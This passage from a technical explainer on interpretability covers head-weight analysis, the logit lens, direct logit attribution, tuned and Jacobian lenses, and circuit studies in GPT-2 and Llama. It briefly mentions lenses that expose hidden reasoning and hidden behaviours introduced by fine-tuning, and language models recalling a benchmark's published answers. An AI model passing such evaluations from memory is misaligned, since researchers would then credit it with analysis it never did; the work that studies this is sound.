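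In GPT-2 small, MAPS found all three Name Movers, both Negative Name Movers and 21 other heads that copy names. Wang's team had classified six of the 21 as Backup Name Movers. The rest may copy names in other tasks, but their weights don't show which tasks.

MAPS can also look for operations not specified in advance. For each head, it finds the 30 tokens whose embeddings the OV matrix lengthens most relative to their original length, and lists the five tokens that the head promotes most in response to each. Elhelo and Geva then asked GPT-4o to describe the pattern in the list or answer that it was unclear. For one head in Pythia-6.9B, the list mapped weeks to months, months to years and years to decades, and GPT-4o described the pattern as extending periods of time. GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the 2,224 heads in two models, with higher rates in the middle and upper layers.

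Five graduate students checked GPT-4o's descriptions for a random sample of 272 heads. For 80% of the heads, GPT-4o was right about whether there was a pattern. In 87% of its failures, it described a pattern that the students couldn't see. If the sample is representative, more than a quarter of all its descriptions were of patterns the students wouldn't see. It rarely missed a real pattern, and the students rated fewer than 2% of its descriptions of real patterns as poor. But they judged each description against the same list of tokens that GPT-4o had seen. They didn't test whether the head performs the described operation in ordinary text, so the descriptions are still hypotheses.

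MAPS doesn't cover the QK matrix or operations that can't be expressed as pairs of single tokens, such as those that depend on position. It also finds fewer patterns in early layers, where heads may work with information that doesn't yet correspond to output tokens.

Two later studies also analyse head weights. In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), a language model receives the weights of a small network with 24 heads and has to identify its induction heads without running any part of it. It can analyse the QK weights as well as the OV weights, which matters because induction heads are defined partly by where they attend. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits weight matrices into simple labelled parts and lists the parts that align best with each head's OV matrix. For one head, the parts on the reading side have labels such as "fires on word prefixes and partial words",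 and those on the writing side include one for code and markup. This separates what a head reads from what it writes, but someone still has to decide whether the labels describe a single function.

### Heads with several roles

A copy score above 95% for names doesn't measure what the head does with other words. Names and countries occupy different rows of $M$, so the same head can copy names and map countries to their capitals. Elhelo and Geva found that all five Name Movers and Negative Name Movers implement other relations, and that many name-copying heads in GPT-2 medium also map a country to its capital or a year to the next one. Gould and colleagues likewise describe successor heads as having tasks besides succession.

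*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) estimates how many heads in GPT-2 small perform more than one task. The study used a sparse autoencoder, a type of network for finding learned features, and examined the ten features most closely tied to each of the 144 heads. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of heads perform at least two tasks. The figure depends on human judgement, since features that look unrelated may belong to one broader task that nobody recognised. To check one case without the autoencoder, the study built a dataset for each of two tasks and ablated the heads of layer 10. Ablating head 10.2 harmed performance the most on both tasks.

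Ablation is also harder to interpret when a head has several roles. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that removing such a head disrupts all its functions together, so we can tell from the damage that the head matters, but not which function was responsible. Weight-based scores can suggest which roles are possible, and attention patterns on the prompts used to study the circuit can narrow them down.

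The same review states that heads appear to take on more roles as models grow. MAPS seems to show the opposite, though it counts only 20 relations in four categories. Among heads that implement at least one of these relations, the share with relations from more than one category was 38% in GPT-2 XL, 20% in Pythia-12B and 11% in Llama-3.1-70B. Heads in larger models could still have just as many roles, with fewer of them among the 20 relations.

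## Are the logit lens and direct logit attribution the same measurement?

Copy and successor scores use the unembedding to convert a head's hypothetical output into token scores. The logit lens and direct logit attribution apply the same step to activations from a real prompt. Both can be derived from the residual sum in a few lines.

Let $x_\ell$ be the residual stream at one position after layer $\ell$, and let $F_k$ be everything that layer $k$ adds to it. Without layer normalisation, the model's logits are

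$$W_U\,x_{\text{final}} = W_U\,x_\ell + \sum_{k>\ell} W_U\,F_k$$

The logit lens keeps only the term $W_U\,x_\ell$ and uses it to rank the whole vocabulary. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) derives the method by setting the updates of all later layers to zero, so the logit lens shows what the model would predict if those layers added nothing to the residual stream.

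For direct logit attribution, the researcher chooses the tokens in advance and splits the final stream into its separate terms $o_c$, one for the embedding and one for each component. If $u_t$ is the row of $W_U$ for token $t$, then

$$\text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John}) = \sum_c (u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}})\cdot o_c$$

and each component's attribution is its own term in this sum.

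Comparing lens readings from consecutive layers shows how the methods are related:

$$u_t\cdot x_\ell - u_t\cdot x_{\ell-1} = u_t\cdot F_\ell$$

The left side is the change in a token's lens score, and the right side is the direct logit attribution of layer $\ell$, so a lens score is a running total of attributions. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) introduces attribution as a way to isolate one layer or head from the aggregate view of the lens. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, which later papers also cite as a source for direct logit attribution.

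### A worked example

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and the vocabulary has three tokens, with the vectors (1, 0) for "Mary", (0, 1) for "John" and (1, 1) for "the". A head writes (2, 0.5) and an MLP writes (−1, 1). Ignoring normalisation and the embedding, the scores are:

| Vector | "Mary" | "John" | "the" | Top token | "Mary" minus "John" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head (2, 0.5) | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | "the" | 1.5 |
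| MLP (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 | 0 | "John" | −2 |
| Sum (1, 1.5) | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | "the" | −0.5 |

A researcher who ranks the tokens would label the head "writes 'the'". One who subtracts the score for "John" from the score for "Mary" would conclude that the head favours "Mary" over "John". Both conclusions are correct and come from the same three scores, because the head raises "the" most and raises "Mary" more than "John". Ranking only the names would have produced the label "writes 'Mary'".

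The MLP's top token is "John", and its attribution also favors "John". But half of the 2-point advantage comes from lowering the logit for "Mary", which the top token doesn't show.

In the last row, the attributions 1.5 and −2 add up to the total of −0.5, but the labels "the" and "John" can't be combined to get the top token of the sum. This makes the attributions more useful for comparing components.

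### What layer normalisation changes

A real model divides the final residual stream by a scale before the unembedding. The logit lens divides each activation by that activation's own scale. Direct logit attribution normally divides every component's output by the scale of the full final stream, saved from the original run, so that the attributions still add up to the logit.

In the example, the scale could be the root mean square of a vector's entries, as in the common variant RMSNorm. It is 1.27 for the sum, 1.46 for the head's output and 1 for the MLP's output. The model's actual logit difference is then −0.39. Three possible treatments give different numbers:

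| Treatment | Head | MLP | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the saved scale of the final stream | 1.18 | −1.57 | −0.39 |
| Use each output's own scale | 1.03 | −2.00 | −0.97 |
| Remove the component and recalculate the scale | 1.61 | −1.42 | 0.19 |

*Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) normalises each head's output separately. Apart from constant bias terms, this preserves each head's ranking of tokens, because it divides all of that head's scores by the same positive number. But it makes small outputs look as large as big ones, so the normalised scores are a poor basis for comparing heads.

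Removing the component and recalculating the normalisation scale gives its exact direct effect. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compared this effect with direct logit attribution for every head in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 texts of 512 tokens. The average discrepancy was 49% of the average size of the exact effect. It was zero in a version of the model fine-tuned without layer normalisation and 58% in a version fine-tuned with it, so the extra training did not remove the error.

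These figures are for the logit of the correct token, and the error may be smaller for a logit difference. Let $r$ be the final stream, $c$ the component's output, $\sigma$ the scale, and $w$ the vector of the token or the difference between two token vectors. Then the exact effect minus the attribution is

$$w\cdot(r-c)\left(\frac{1}{\sigma(r)}-\frac{1}{\sigma(r-c)}\right)$$

The error therefore depends on how large the rest of the stream's dot product with $w$ is. For a logit difference, that dot product excludes anything that raises both tokens' logits equally.

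### Different questions, one projection

Researchers usually use the logit lens to find a label and direct logit attribution to find direct edges to the output, so the first counts as a functionality method and the second as a connectivity method. The distinction has no mathematical basis, and researchers also use each method for the other purpose.

For example, *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) uses direct logit attribution to study what heads do in a model that places digits in a grid. For each digit, it separates cases where the digit is already in a column from cases where it isn't. When the digit is already there, one head lowers its score throughout the column and slightly raises it in neighbouring columns. This supports a functional label for the head, such as "rules out digits already in the column".

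*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses the logit lens to find where a model suppresses the correct answer to a character-counting question. It tracks the answer's logit before each attention layer and each MLP. The difference between two consecutive readings is the direct logit attribution of the attention layer or MLP between them, except that the logit lens recomputes the normalisation for each reading.

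Attribution can also trace a head's contribution back to the prompt. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) splits it by source position:

$$u_t\cdot o_i = \sum_{j\le i} A_{ij}\; u_t\cdot W_{OV}\,x_j$$

Each term is the amount the head adds to the logit of token $t$ by reading position $j$. Value-weighted attention patterns measure only the length of the vector the head reads, whereas this score also depends on the vector's direction. The score shows which words the head used and which answer's logit they raised, so it helps both to trace connections and to identify functions.

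*IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) divides a token's probability, rather than its logit, among layers. The method starts from integrated gradients, but its default calculation reduces to the difference between the lens probabilities at consecutive chosen layers. When Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered "Hanoi", which it splits into "H" and "anoi", the last layer accounted for 0.59 of the probability of "anoi". For the earlier word "capital", nearly all the probability was present by layer 12. Nguyen acknowledges that the method ignores each layer's effects through later layers. Nguyen has also proposed an ablation test of whether the results identify the layers that matter, but has not yet run it.

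### When a layer uses other directions

The logit lens works only if intermediate layers encode predictions in roughly the same directions as the final layer. As *interpreting GPT* points out, a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still do the same computation, and the lens would then return nonsense. The post suggests that GPT-2 mostly avoids this because each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, which makes it easy to keep the same directions, and because training penalises large weights, which favours many small changes. In the largest GPT-2 model, the lens showed the predicted continuation of "an aut" changing from "oreceptor" to "oregressive".

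The logit lens is less suited to other models. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, Belrose and colleagues found that the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some tokens. In most layers, its average prediction differed from the model's average final prediction by a KL divergence of 4 to 5 bits. By comparison, the divergence between the average final predictions of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters is 0.0068 bits.

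Their solution, the tuned lens, transforms the activation before applying the logit lens:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(x) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell\,x + b_\ell)$$

The logit lens treats all later updates as zero. The tuned lens replaces that zero with a constant $b_\ell$, much as optimal ablation replaces a zero with a better constant. It also uses a matrix $A_\ell$ to translate the layer's directions into those of the final layer. Gradient descent fits both so that the lens's predictions match the model's final predictions as closely as possible. The tuned lens predicted text much better than the logit lens and was far less biased.

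Matching the final predictions is a questionable goal for a lens meant to show what the model has computed so far, because a fitted lens may predict the answer from clues in the activation before the model has computed it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that on prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens tended to show the final answer instead of that step. They consider it less useful than the plain logit lens for studying internal computation.

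This makes it harder to interpret a result in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026). For the prompt "It was the best of times, it was the", the logit lens shows the path from "best" to "worst" only at layers 9 to 11. The tuned lens shows it six layers earlier. The model may start computing "worst" that early, or the fitted lens may be predicting the answer before the model has computed it. One would have to intervene on the early layers to tell which.

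Direct logit attribution doesn't have this problem in the same form. An early head's output enters the final sum as its own term, so its direct contribution is well defined regardless of how the layers in between use that output. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) uses a tuned-lens variant to correct a bias that affects early heads. The corrected score estimates how the head's output would look after translation into the final layer's directions, so it no longer measures a direct contribution.

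### Information meant for later components

Both methods can miss information that only later components use. Suppose the worked example had a third dimension in which all three token vectors were zero. A head that wrote (0, 0, 5) would score 0 for every token, even if a later head used that signal. In a real model, the 50,000 token vectors normally span the whole stream, so such a signal is more likely to appear as a meaningless list of tokens than as a row of zeros.

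*interpreting GPT* describes a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma". GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word reached the top of the lens's ranking only in the last few layers. The model must have kept the information it needed to copy the word, although the lens at the last position didn't show it. A later addition to the post found that "plasma" remained unusually visible at its first occurrence, where a late attention head could retrieve it.

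Gurnee and colleagues designed the Jacobian lens to find information that may affect the model's words later, even if it doesn't affect the next token. For each layer, they average the derivative

$$J_\ell = \text{average of}\; \frac{\partial x_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial x_{\ell,t}}$$

over a thousand prompts, all positions $t$, and all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards. The derivative describes how a small change in the activation at $t$ would alter the final stream at $t'$. The lens multiplies an activation by $J_\ell$, then applies normalisation and the unembedding as usual. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ changes nothing.

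The Jacobian lens uses a derivative that includes effects through later components, which the logit lens and direct logit attribution leave out. It averages this derivative over many other texts, so it shows what an activation tends to make the model say, not what the activation did on the prompt under study. Attribution patching uses the same kind of derivative but calculates it for that prompt.

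In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to evaluate 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. At one token of the copied sentence, the top words in the Jacobian lens changed from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven" in successively later layers. None of these words appeared in the output, and in the final layers the lens showed the next piece of the sentence instead. *Silent Alarm* (2026) therefore warns against reading a Jacobian lens result as a prediction of the next token.

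The readings are still noisy in roughly the first third of the layers, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the model or the lens causes the noise. The lens can also output only single tokens, so "blackmail" appears only as the fragment "black". Their template lens instead averages the activations just before a given word would appear, in passages written for that purpose. It recovered "blackmail" as a whole word, but like the tuned lens it sometimes shows the answer too early.

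Two later papers build on the Jacobian lens. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) uses a variant that filters the derivatives, which vary with the prompt and position, to detect hidden behaviours introduced by fine-tuning. *MicroLens* (2026) presents a viewer that combines two lenses with editing, so a researcher can change the activation behind a reading and check whether this affects the output. This responds to Barez and colleagues' objection that logit lens readings are correlational. Without such a test, it is safer to follow *The Latin Substrate* (2026), which uses only the last ten layers and treats the lens as evidence of what one can decode, not of what causes the output.

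### When later heads erase an output

Direct logit attribution has a further weakness, because a component's output can stay in the sum on paper after later components have cancelled it. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found this in GELU-4L, a model with four layers. They measured how much of a head's output $o$ remained in the stream $x$ with the ratio

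$$\frac{x\cdot o}{\lVert o\rVert^2}$$

which is 1 when the whole output is present and 0 when nothing remains in its direction. For head 0.2, the ratio stayed near 1 through layer 1, then fell to 0.12 after the attention heads in layer 2. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction, and together they erased about 91% of the output. When the researchers removed head 0.2's output from what those heads read through their values, the ratio stayed at 0.91. Most of the erasure was therefore a response to head 0.2.

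In the worked example, a later head that erased 90% of the first head's output would write (−1.8, −0.45). The two heads' attributions would be 1.5 and −1.35, which suggests that one strongly supports "Mary" and the other strongly opposes it. But if the researcher removed the first head, the second would have nothing to erase, so the logit difference would fall by only 0.15. This is the first head's total effect, and it is much smaller than its direct effect of 1.5.

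Janiak's team also constructed prompts that make head 0.2 look important. One prompt describes something in a cupboard as "either on the top or on the", and the model continues with "bottom". According to direct logit attribution, head 0.2 favours "bottom" over "top". But when they replaced the head's input with 300 samples of unrelated text, its attribution hardly changed. The same replacement had a severe effect on four other heads with high attributions on these prompts.

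The attribution correctly measures the term that head 0.2 adds to the sum, but it implicitly compares the head's output with zero, and the head writes in much the same direction whatever the text. Resample ablation would instead compare that output with the head's output on another text, and would show little direct effect. A logit lens applied after each layer might show the same tokens rising and then falling, but it couldn't identify the heads responsible.

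Janiak and colleagues recommend using activation patching alongside direct logit attribution, and averaging over prompts with different correct answers, which can cancel a constant push towards one token. They studied one head in one small model, so it is unclear how common the problem is. But repeating the measurement with unrelated text is simple, and worth doing before adding a head to a circuit based only on its attribution.

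## How do the two kinds of evidence combine in a full analysis?

Lan and colleagues applied both stages to GPT-2 small, first searching for important components and then labeling what they do. They wanted to know how the model continues sequences of numerals, number words and months, and whether it uses the same components for all three.

Their prompts spread each sequence over several short statements, such as "… Jeremy born in 4. Craig born in 5. Elizabeth born in", which should continue with "6". The model therefore has to pick out the sequence members from the other words before it can continue the sequence. For each task, they generated 1,536 prompts from the same templates, with sequences between 1 and 12 to match the twelve months. They kept only prompts on which the model gave the right answer at least twice the probability of the wrong one.

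### Pruning down to 80%

The search for the circuit worked as follows:

1. Start with all 144 heads and 12 MLPs.
2. Go from the last layer to the first, replacing one component at a time with its average activation on the corrupted prompts. If the logit difference stays at or above 80% of the full model's, leave the component out. Otherwise put it back.
3. Do the same from the first layer to the last.
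4. Repeat both sweeps until a sweep removes nothing.
5. Test the connections between the remaining components by path patching, again with a limit of 80%, and drop any component that has no connections left.

ACDC limits the damage from each removal, whereas this method limits the total damage. Suppose removing a head lowers the circuit's score by 10 points. The method removes the head if the circuit still scores 95%, but keeps it if earlier removals have already lowered the score to 85%. The finished circuits scored 81.0% on numerals, 81.1% on number words and 80.3% on months, but these scores mostly reflect the chosen limit, so they are weak evidence that the circuits are good.

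Running each circuit on the other tasks is more informative. The number-word circuit kept 87% of performance on numerals and 104% on months, but the months circuit kept only 44% on numerals and 32% on number words. The circuit for the name task gave a negative logit difference on all three sequence tasks. So the sequence tasks share components, though number words seem to need more components than months do.

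The next table shows how much removing one head reduces performance. In each cell, the first figure is for removal from the circuit and the second is for removal from the full model.

| Head | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44% / 5% | 79% / 92% | 52% / 30% |
| 4.4 | 33% / 13% | 34% / 52% | 73% / 54% |
| 7.11 | 42% / 47% | 45% / 62% | 45% / 47% |
| 9.1 | 35% / 9% | 28% / 30% | 43% / 44% |

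On numerals, head 9.1 looks four times as important in the circuit as in the full model. Lan and colleagues suggest that the full model has backup routes for numerals, or that some of these heads are backups. Either way, the circuit figures alone would overstate how much the model normally depends on head 9.1 to continue "2 3 4 5".

### From important heads to labelled heads

Head 0.1 shows why a large loss in performance when a head is removed isn't enough to identify the head's function. Wang's team had classed it as a Duplicate Token Head, and Lan and colleagues found nothing in its attention specific to sequences. They think it probably responds to any repetition, and their prompts repeat words such as "born in" several times. The model needs the head for these prompts, but perhaps because of the repeated words rather than the sequences.

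The label for head 4.4, "sequence member detection", has better support from the prompts that mixed ordered months with unordered numbers. Names didn't attend to other names, so the head doesn't simply match words of the same type. This is evidence about where the head reads, but what it writes remains untested.

At the end of the prompt, head 7.11 attends more to recent sequence members than to earlier ones. Elsewhere in the text, it also behaves like a previous-token head. Lan and colleagues propose that it carries information about the sequence to the last position, but also consider that it might detect when the next member is due. It is the only head in the table whose removal lowers performance by more than 40% in every test, yet its role is the least certain among the three heads in the main sub-circuit.

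### Head 9.1 and MLP 9

Taken alone, the attention pattern and successor scores of head 9.1 suggest that it produces the next member of the sequence. At the last position, it attends almost only to the most recent member. Its successor score for the numerals 1 to 97 is 87.37%, the highest of any head, against an average of 3.29%. For number words, its score is 90.63%. For the input "78", the top three tokens from its OV matrix are "79", "80" and "81".

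In 99.7% of numeral prompts, the logit lens showed the last member of the sequence as the top token after layer 8 and the next member as the top token after layer 9. The same change occurred in 97.3% of month prompts and 90.9% of number-word prompts. Lan and colleagues conclude that MLP 9 is largely responsible for finding the next member, and that head 9.1 may only strengthen the signal or act as a backup.

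They support this with ablation, but their figures conflict. The main text reports a loss of more than 90% after removing MLP 9, while the detailed results give 71% on numerals and 84% on number words and months. Removing MLP 0 causes a larger loss on both number words (96%) and months (85%), which they explain by treating MLP 0 as an extension of the embedding. The size of the loss therefore can't show that MLP 9 calculates successors.

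The lens evidence also has a gap, because head 9.1 and MLP 9 are in the same layer and the published readings come after each layer's MLP. The change between layers 8 and 9 therefore includes the head's output as well as the MLP's. A reading taken after layer 9's attention heads but before its MLP would separate the two contributions, at least for the numeral and number-word prompts, where the head's weights can produce the answer.

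The months task avoids this problem. Head 9.1's OV matrix doesn't turn a month into the next month, and the only other layer 9 head in the months circuit is 9.5, whose removal lowers performance by just 4%. If the change from "August" to "September" happens in layer 9, MLP 9 is by far the most likely source. The evidence that MLP 9 writes the answer is therefore strongest for months, and it depends on the ablations, the OV scores and the lens together.

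It is unclear why removing head 9.1 lowers performance on months by 43%, since the head doesn't write the next month in the OV test. Its top tokens for "August" are "ighth", "eighth" and "ninth". It is also the only head that turns a month into the next rank, as from "February" to "third", although it does so only 31.25% of the time. The head may write "ninth", which MLP 9 then converts to "September". Lan and colleagues don't test this, but path patching could. If this explanation is right, corrupting only the signal from head 9.1 to MLP 9 should cause most of the drop in performance, and corrupting only the head's direct path to the output should cause little of it. Alternatively, the head may write months on real prompts, where the residual stream it reads contains more information than the OV test provides.

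Across the three tasks, head 9.1's successor scores are a poor guide to how much the model relies on it. The head scores high on numerals, where removing it from the full model lowers performance by 9%, but it cannot output the next month in the months task, where removing it lowers performance by 44%. The evidence supports the claims that the head can map a number to its successor and that the model uses it on months. It does not establish, for this head, the broader claim that the shared components have the same function in all three tasks.

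### The same roles in Llama-2-7B

Lan and colleagues found three important heads among the 1,024 in Llama-2-7B: 5.25, 16.0 and 20.17. In head 5.25, as in GPT-2's head 4.4, sequence members attend to each other only when they are in order. Head 20.17 resembles GPT-2's head 9.1. It attends to the last member of the sequence and has a successor score of 33.3%, compared with an average of 0.46%. Removing it reduced performance by 57% on numerals, 40% on number words and 27% on months.

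The search was less thorough than in GPT-2, with a single backward sweep and prompts made up only of sequence members. It found heads with similar attention and outputs in a second model, but the study reports only the important heads from circuits of 80 to 100 components, so it doesn't establish that the heads are connected in the same way.

Removing the whole set of heads from a sequence circuit also ruined 92% to 100% of two-digit additions and subtractions. Removing sets of 100 random heads ruined 33% of the additions and 20% of the subtractions. But these experiments replaced the activations of more than 80 heads with zeros, which can disrupt a model in many ways. Removing only the three important heads had a smaller effect, ruining 37% of the answers to 43 questions such as which month comes nine months after August. Removing three random heads ruined 13%.

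### Separating transport from comparison

The year task, whose circuit ACDC later partly recovered, shows the two kinds of evidence working together more cleanly. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". They measured the total probability of end years above 32 minus that of years up to and including 32. GPT-2 small scored 81.7%.

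In the corrupted prompts, the start year always ended in 01. A component that normally raises all the years above the start year would then raise all those above 01, including wrong answers such as 15, so corrupting it should lower the score. Hanna and colleagues worked backwards from the output by path patching and found that MLPs 8 to 11 and head 9.1 mattered most. MLP 9 in turn depended on head 9.1, and MLP 8 depended on six heads in layers 5 to 8. With nearly all other routes corrupted, the circuit kept 89.5% of the original performance. Corrupting the circuit and leaving the rest intact reduced the score to −36.6%.

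At this point they knew which components mattered, but not which ones compared the years. Attention patterns showed that the heads attended from the end of the prompt to the last two digits of the start year. The logit lens, applied to the heads' outputs, showed a peak at the start year, which isn't a valid answer. Applied to MLPs 9 and 10, it showed higher scores for years after the start year. So the heads bring the year to the last position, and the MLPs turn it into a preference for later years.

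MLP 8 did not fit this division, and a further patching experiment explained why. Hanna and colleagues corrupted each MLP's direct route to the output and, separately, its routes through later MLPs:

| Component | What the logit lens shows | Loss through the direct route | Loss through later MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | A diagonal pattern, with no general preference for later years | 14% | 39% |
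| MLP 9 | Higher scores for years above the start year | 28% | 32% |
| MLP 10 | Higher scores for years above the start year | 56% | 16% |
| MLP 11 | Higher scores for roughly the next 50 years | Not reported | None possible |

MLP 8 mainly prepares information for later MLPs, so a lens that shows direct effects on the output reveals little about it. Hanna and colleagues checked the lens results for individual neurons by patching each neuron's direct path to the output, and found the same patterns at a different scale.

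The neurons show how an MLP can do the comparison without any one neuron doing it. If neuron $n$ has activation $a_n(s)$ for start year $s$ and writes in the fixed direction $w_n$, its neurons together add

$$\sum_n a_n(s)\,(u_y \cdot w_n)$$

to the score of end year $y$, where $u_y$ is that year's unembedding vector. A change in the start year can only rescale each neuron's pattern over the end years or reverse its sign. It can't move the cutoff from 32 to 67. But the sum can change shape, and the ten most important of MLP 10's 3,072 neurons already produced a rough version of the comparison.

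It is less clear how the MLPs obtain the right activations. The heads' outputs arrange the start years in order along a curve that looks useful for comparing them, but removing the dimensions that contain the curve hardly affected performance. The label "greater-than" also needs qualifying, because GPT-2 uses the same circuit and wrongly predicts later years when a prompt says an event ended in 17YY and asks when it started.

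Head 9.1 appears in both studies, and the results may explain each other. A head that reads "78" and writes "79", "80" and "81" would directly help the model, while copying "78" would not, because the start year counts as wrong. This could be why head 9.1 has a notable direct effect on the year task as well as supplying input to MLP 9. Hanna and colleagues describe it only as one of the heads that pass on the year, and the lens plots in their main text are for other heads.

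### Number comparison in newer models

*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) tested six models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters on questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?". The models answer yes or no instead of completing a year, so the study tests a related ability and doesn't directly replicate the GPT-2 circuit.

In Qwen2.5-3B, patching heads 24.5 and 24.7 recovered 37% and 20% of the logit difference, and no other head recovered more than 8%. To find out whether these heads create the answer or pass it on, Bhardia and colleagues plotted activations along their two main directions of variation. Activations for prompts answered "yes" and "no" overlapped before layer 24 and separated after it. The other Qwen models had a similar structure. In Llama 3 and Gemma 2, the activations had already separated several layers before the head with the largest patching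 effect, suggesting that this head only carries or strengthens the signal.

The same patching result can have two different explanations, and evidence about the activations helps researchers choose between them. The evidence for Qwen is not conclusive, because two groups that overlap in a two-dimensional plot may still be separable in a direction the plot leaves out. Even so, the contrast between the model families is a good reason not to assume that a labelled head in one model has a counterpart in another.

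### Giving the labelling to an AI agent

Assigning these labels by hand takes a long time. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an AI agent to do it for circuits that other researchers had already found. The agent uses Claude Opus 4.1, a language model from 2025, and works on one component at a time:

1. It receives 20 prompts from the task, with attention patterns and logit lens results for ten of them.
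2. It proposes several hypotheses and chooses experiments to test them. It can request attention patterns, logit lens readings or activation patching, and can write new prompts.
3. It revises its hypotheses in light of the results and continues until it settles on a description.
4. Claude then groups the components by their descriptions, without further experiments.

The agent averaged 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds per component. For comparison, a simpler system gave Claude a fixed set of results and asked for a description in one step, much as MAPS did with GPT-4o.

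Haklay and colleagues tested both systems on six published analyses, including the name task and the year task. They used GPT-5 as a judge to match each description to a published one. Both systems often came close to the published results but usually didn't fully match them. The agent did about as well as the one-step system, although it had designed its own experiments.

The score doesn't measure how a system reached its answer, so this tie doesn't show that the experiments were useless. Some of the tests are also easy to pass. The answer key for the year task has only two groups, all the heads and all the MLPs, so a system could group the components perfectly just by knowing their type. A random match to one of the two descriptions would be right half the time.

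The agent's account of head 9.9 in the name task shows a more serious difficulty. It described the head as identifying the person who isn't acting and promoting that name as the recipient, which attributes the function of the S-Inhibition Heads to head 9.9 as well as its own. The agent had no path patching tool, so it couldn't directly trace what determined the head's attention. Checking against the answer key wouldn't necessarily reveal the error, since the key describes heads like 9.9 as "identifying and outputting the indirect object" and mentions the influence of the S-Inhibition Heads only afterwards.

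Claude may also have recalled some of the answers from its training data. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the name circuit without any experimental results, it listed the classes of heads with mostly correct layer and head numbers. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. On a task that requires tracking which object is in which box, Claude didn't recognise the study but could still guess a similar mechanism from the prompt.

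One test of whether Claude relied on memory mixed the experimental results for the name task with randomly shuffled versions of them. Claude's accuracy dropped substantially once the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, so memory can't fully explain its answers. Below that level, accuracy hardly changed, either because Claude could still detect the pattern despite the noise or because it remembered the answer.

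### Published labels as an answer key

The published labels also contain errors. An earlier study had called head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head. Haklay and colleagues found that, on 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The head could still have that role on the name task, but the agent's experiments on that task didn't consistently show it either.

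Heads that are important for the same task may not all do the same thing. On the box task, the published analysis labels 40 heads in LLaMA-7B "value fetchers" because they supposedly retrieve the correct object. In a test with 500 prompts, only 12 of the 40 attended most to the correct object more than half the time. Head 15.5 did so in 90% of cases and head 14.13 in 2%. For head 24.5, the top token in the logit lens was a wrong object from the prompt in 66% of cases.

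Turning a paper into an answer key can also introduce mistakes. The key for the year task lists MLP 8 among the components that directly make later years more likely, but Hanna and colleagues found that MLP 8 doesn't show this pattern and works mainly through other MLPs. An agent's correct description of MLP 8 would therefore not match the key.

Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a score that doesn't use human labels. If two heads have the same function, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. They exchange the heads' QK weights and OV weights in separate experiments and define the distance between the heads as

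$$d(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{QK}}+\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the predicted probabilities change. A grouping scores close to 1 if heads are much closer to their own group than to any other, and below 0 if they tend to be closer to another group.

On the name task in GPT-2, the published groups scored 0.21, random groups −0.28 and the agent's groups 0.03 on average. Over five tasks, the published groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21. This is better than chance, but it suggests that even these human-made groups are fairly loose. The score also covers only attention heads and does not depend on the groups' labels, so swapping the labels of the Name Movers and the S-Inhibition Heads would not change it.

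Published labels are useful for finding where an agent and a human analysis disagree, but they are not reliable enough to decide which is right. Newer models may well be better at the experiments, but they are also more likely to have seen the published answers. A fairer test would use circuits with no published description and settle disagreements with new experiments on the component.

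## Can an intervention show what a component computes?

A patching experiment can settle a disagreement over a component's label if its two prompts differ only in the property under dispute. Replacing an activation $h_b$ with $h_s$ from another prompt adds $h_s - h_b$, so whatever the two activations have in common is unchanged. In the Mary and John prompt, patching a head from a sentence with three unrelated names removes the repeated name, its position and the fact of the repetition together, so a fall in the logit difference shows only that the head matters. If the second prompt changes the names but repeats one in the same place, a fall is evidence that the head carries the name itself.

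### Separating names from positions

To separate the two signals that the S-Inhibition Heads could send to the Name Movers, the repeated name and the position where it first occurred, Wang and colleagues had to vary them independently, since simply making Mary the giver would change both. They built six sets of sentences and patched the outputs of all four heads from each set into the original prompts. In terms of the Mary and John prompt, the sets and results are:

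| Prompt that supplies the heads' outputs | Repeated name | Position of its first occurrence | "Mary" minus "John" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "When Mary and John …, John gave" | Original | Original | 3.55 |
| "When Anna and Paul …, Paul gave" | Unrelated | Original | 2.45 |
| "When John and Mary …, Mary gave" | Switched | Original | 1.77 |
| "When John and Mary …, John gave" | Original | Switched | −0.99 |
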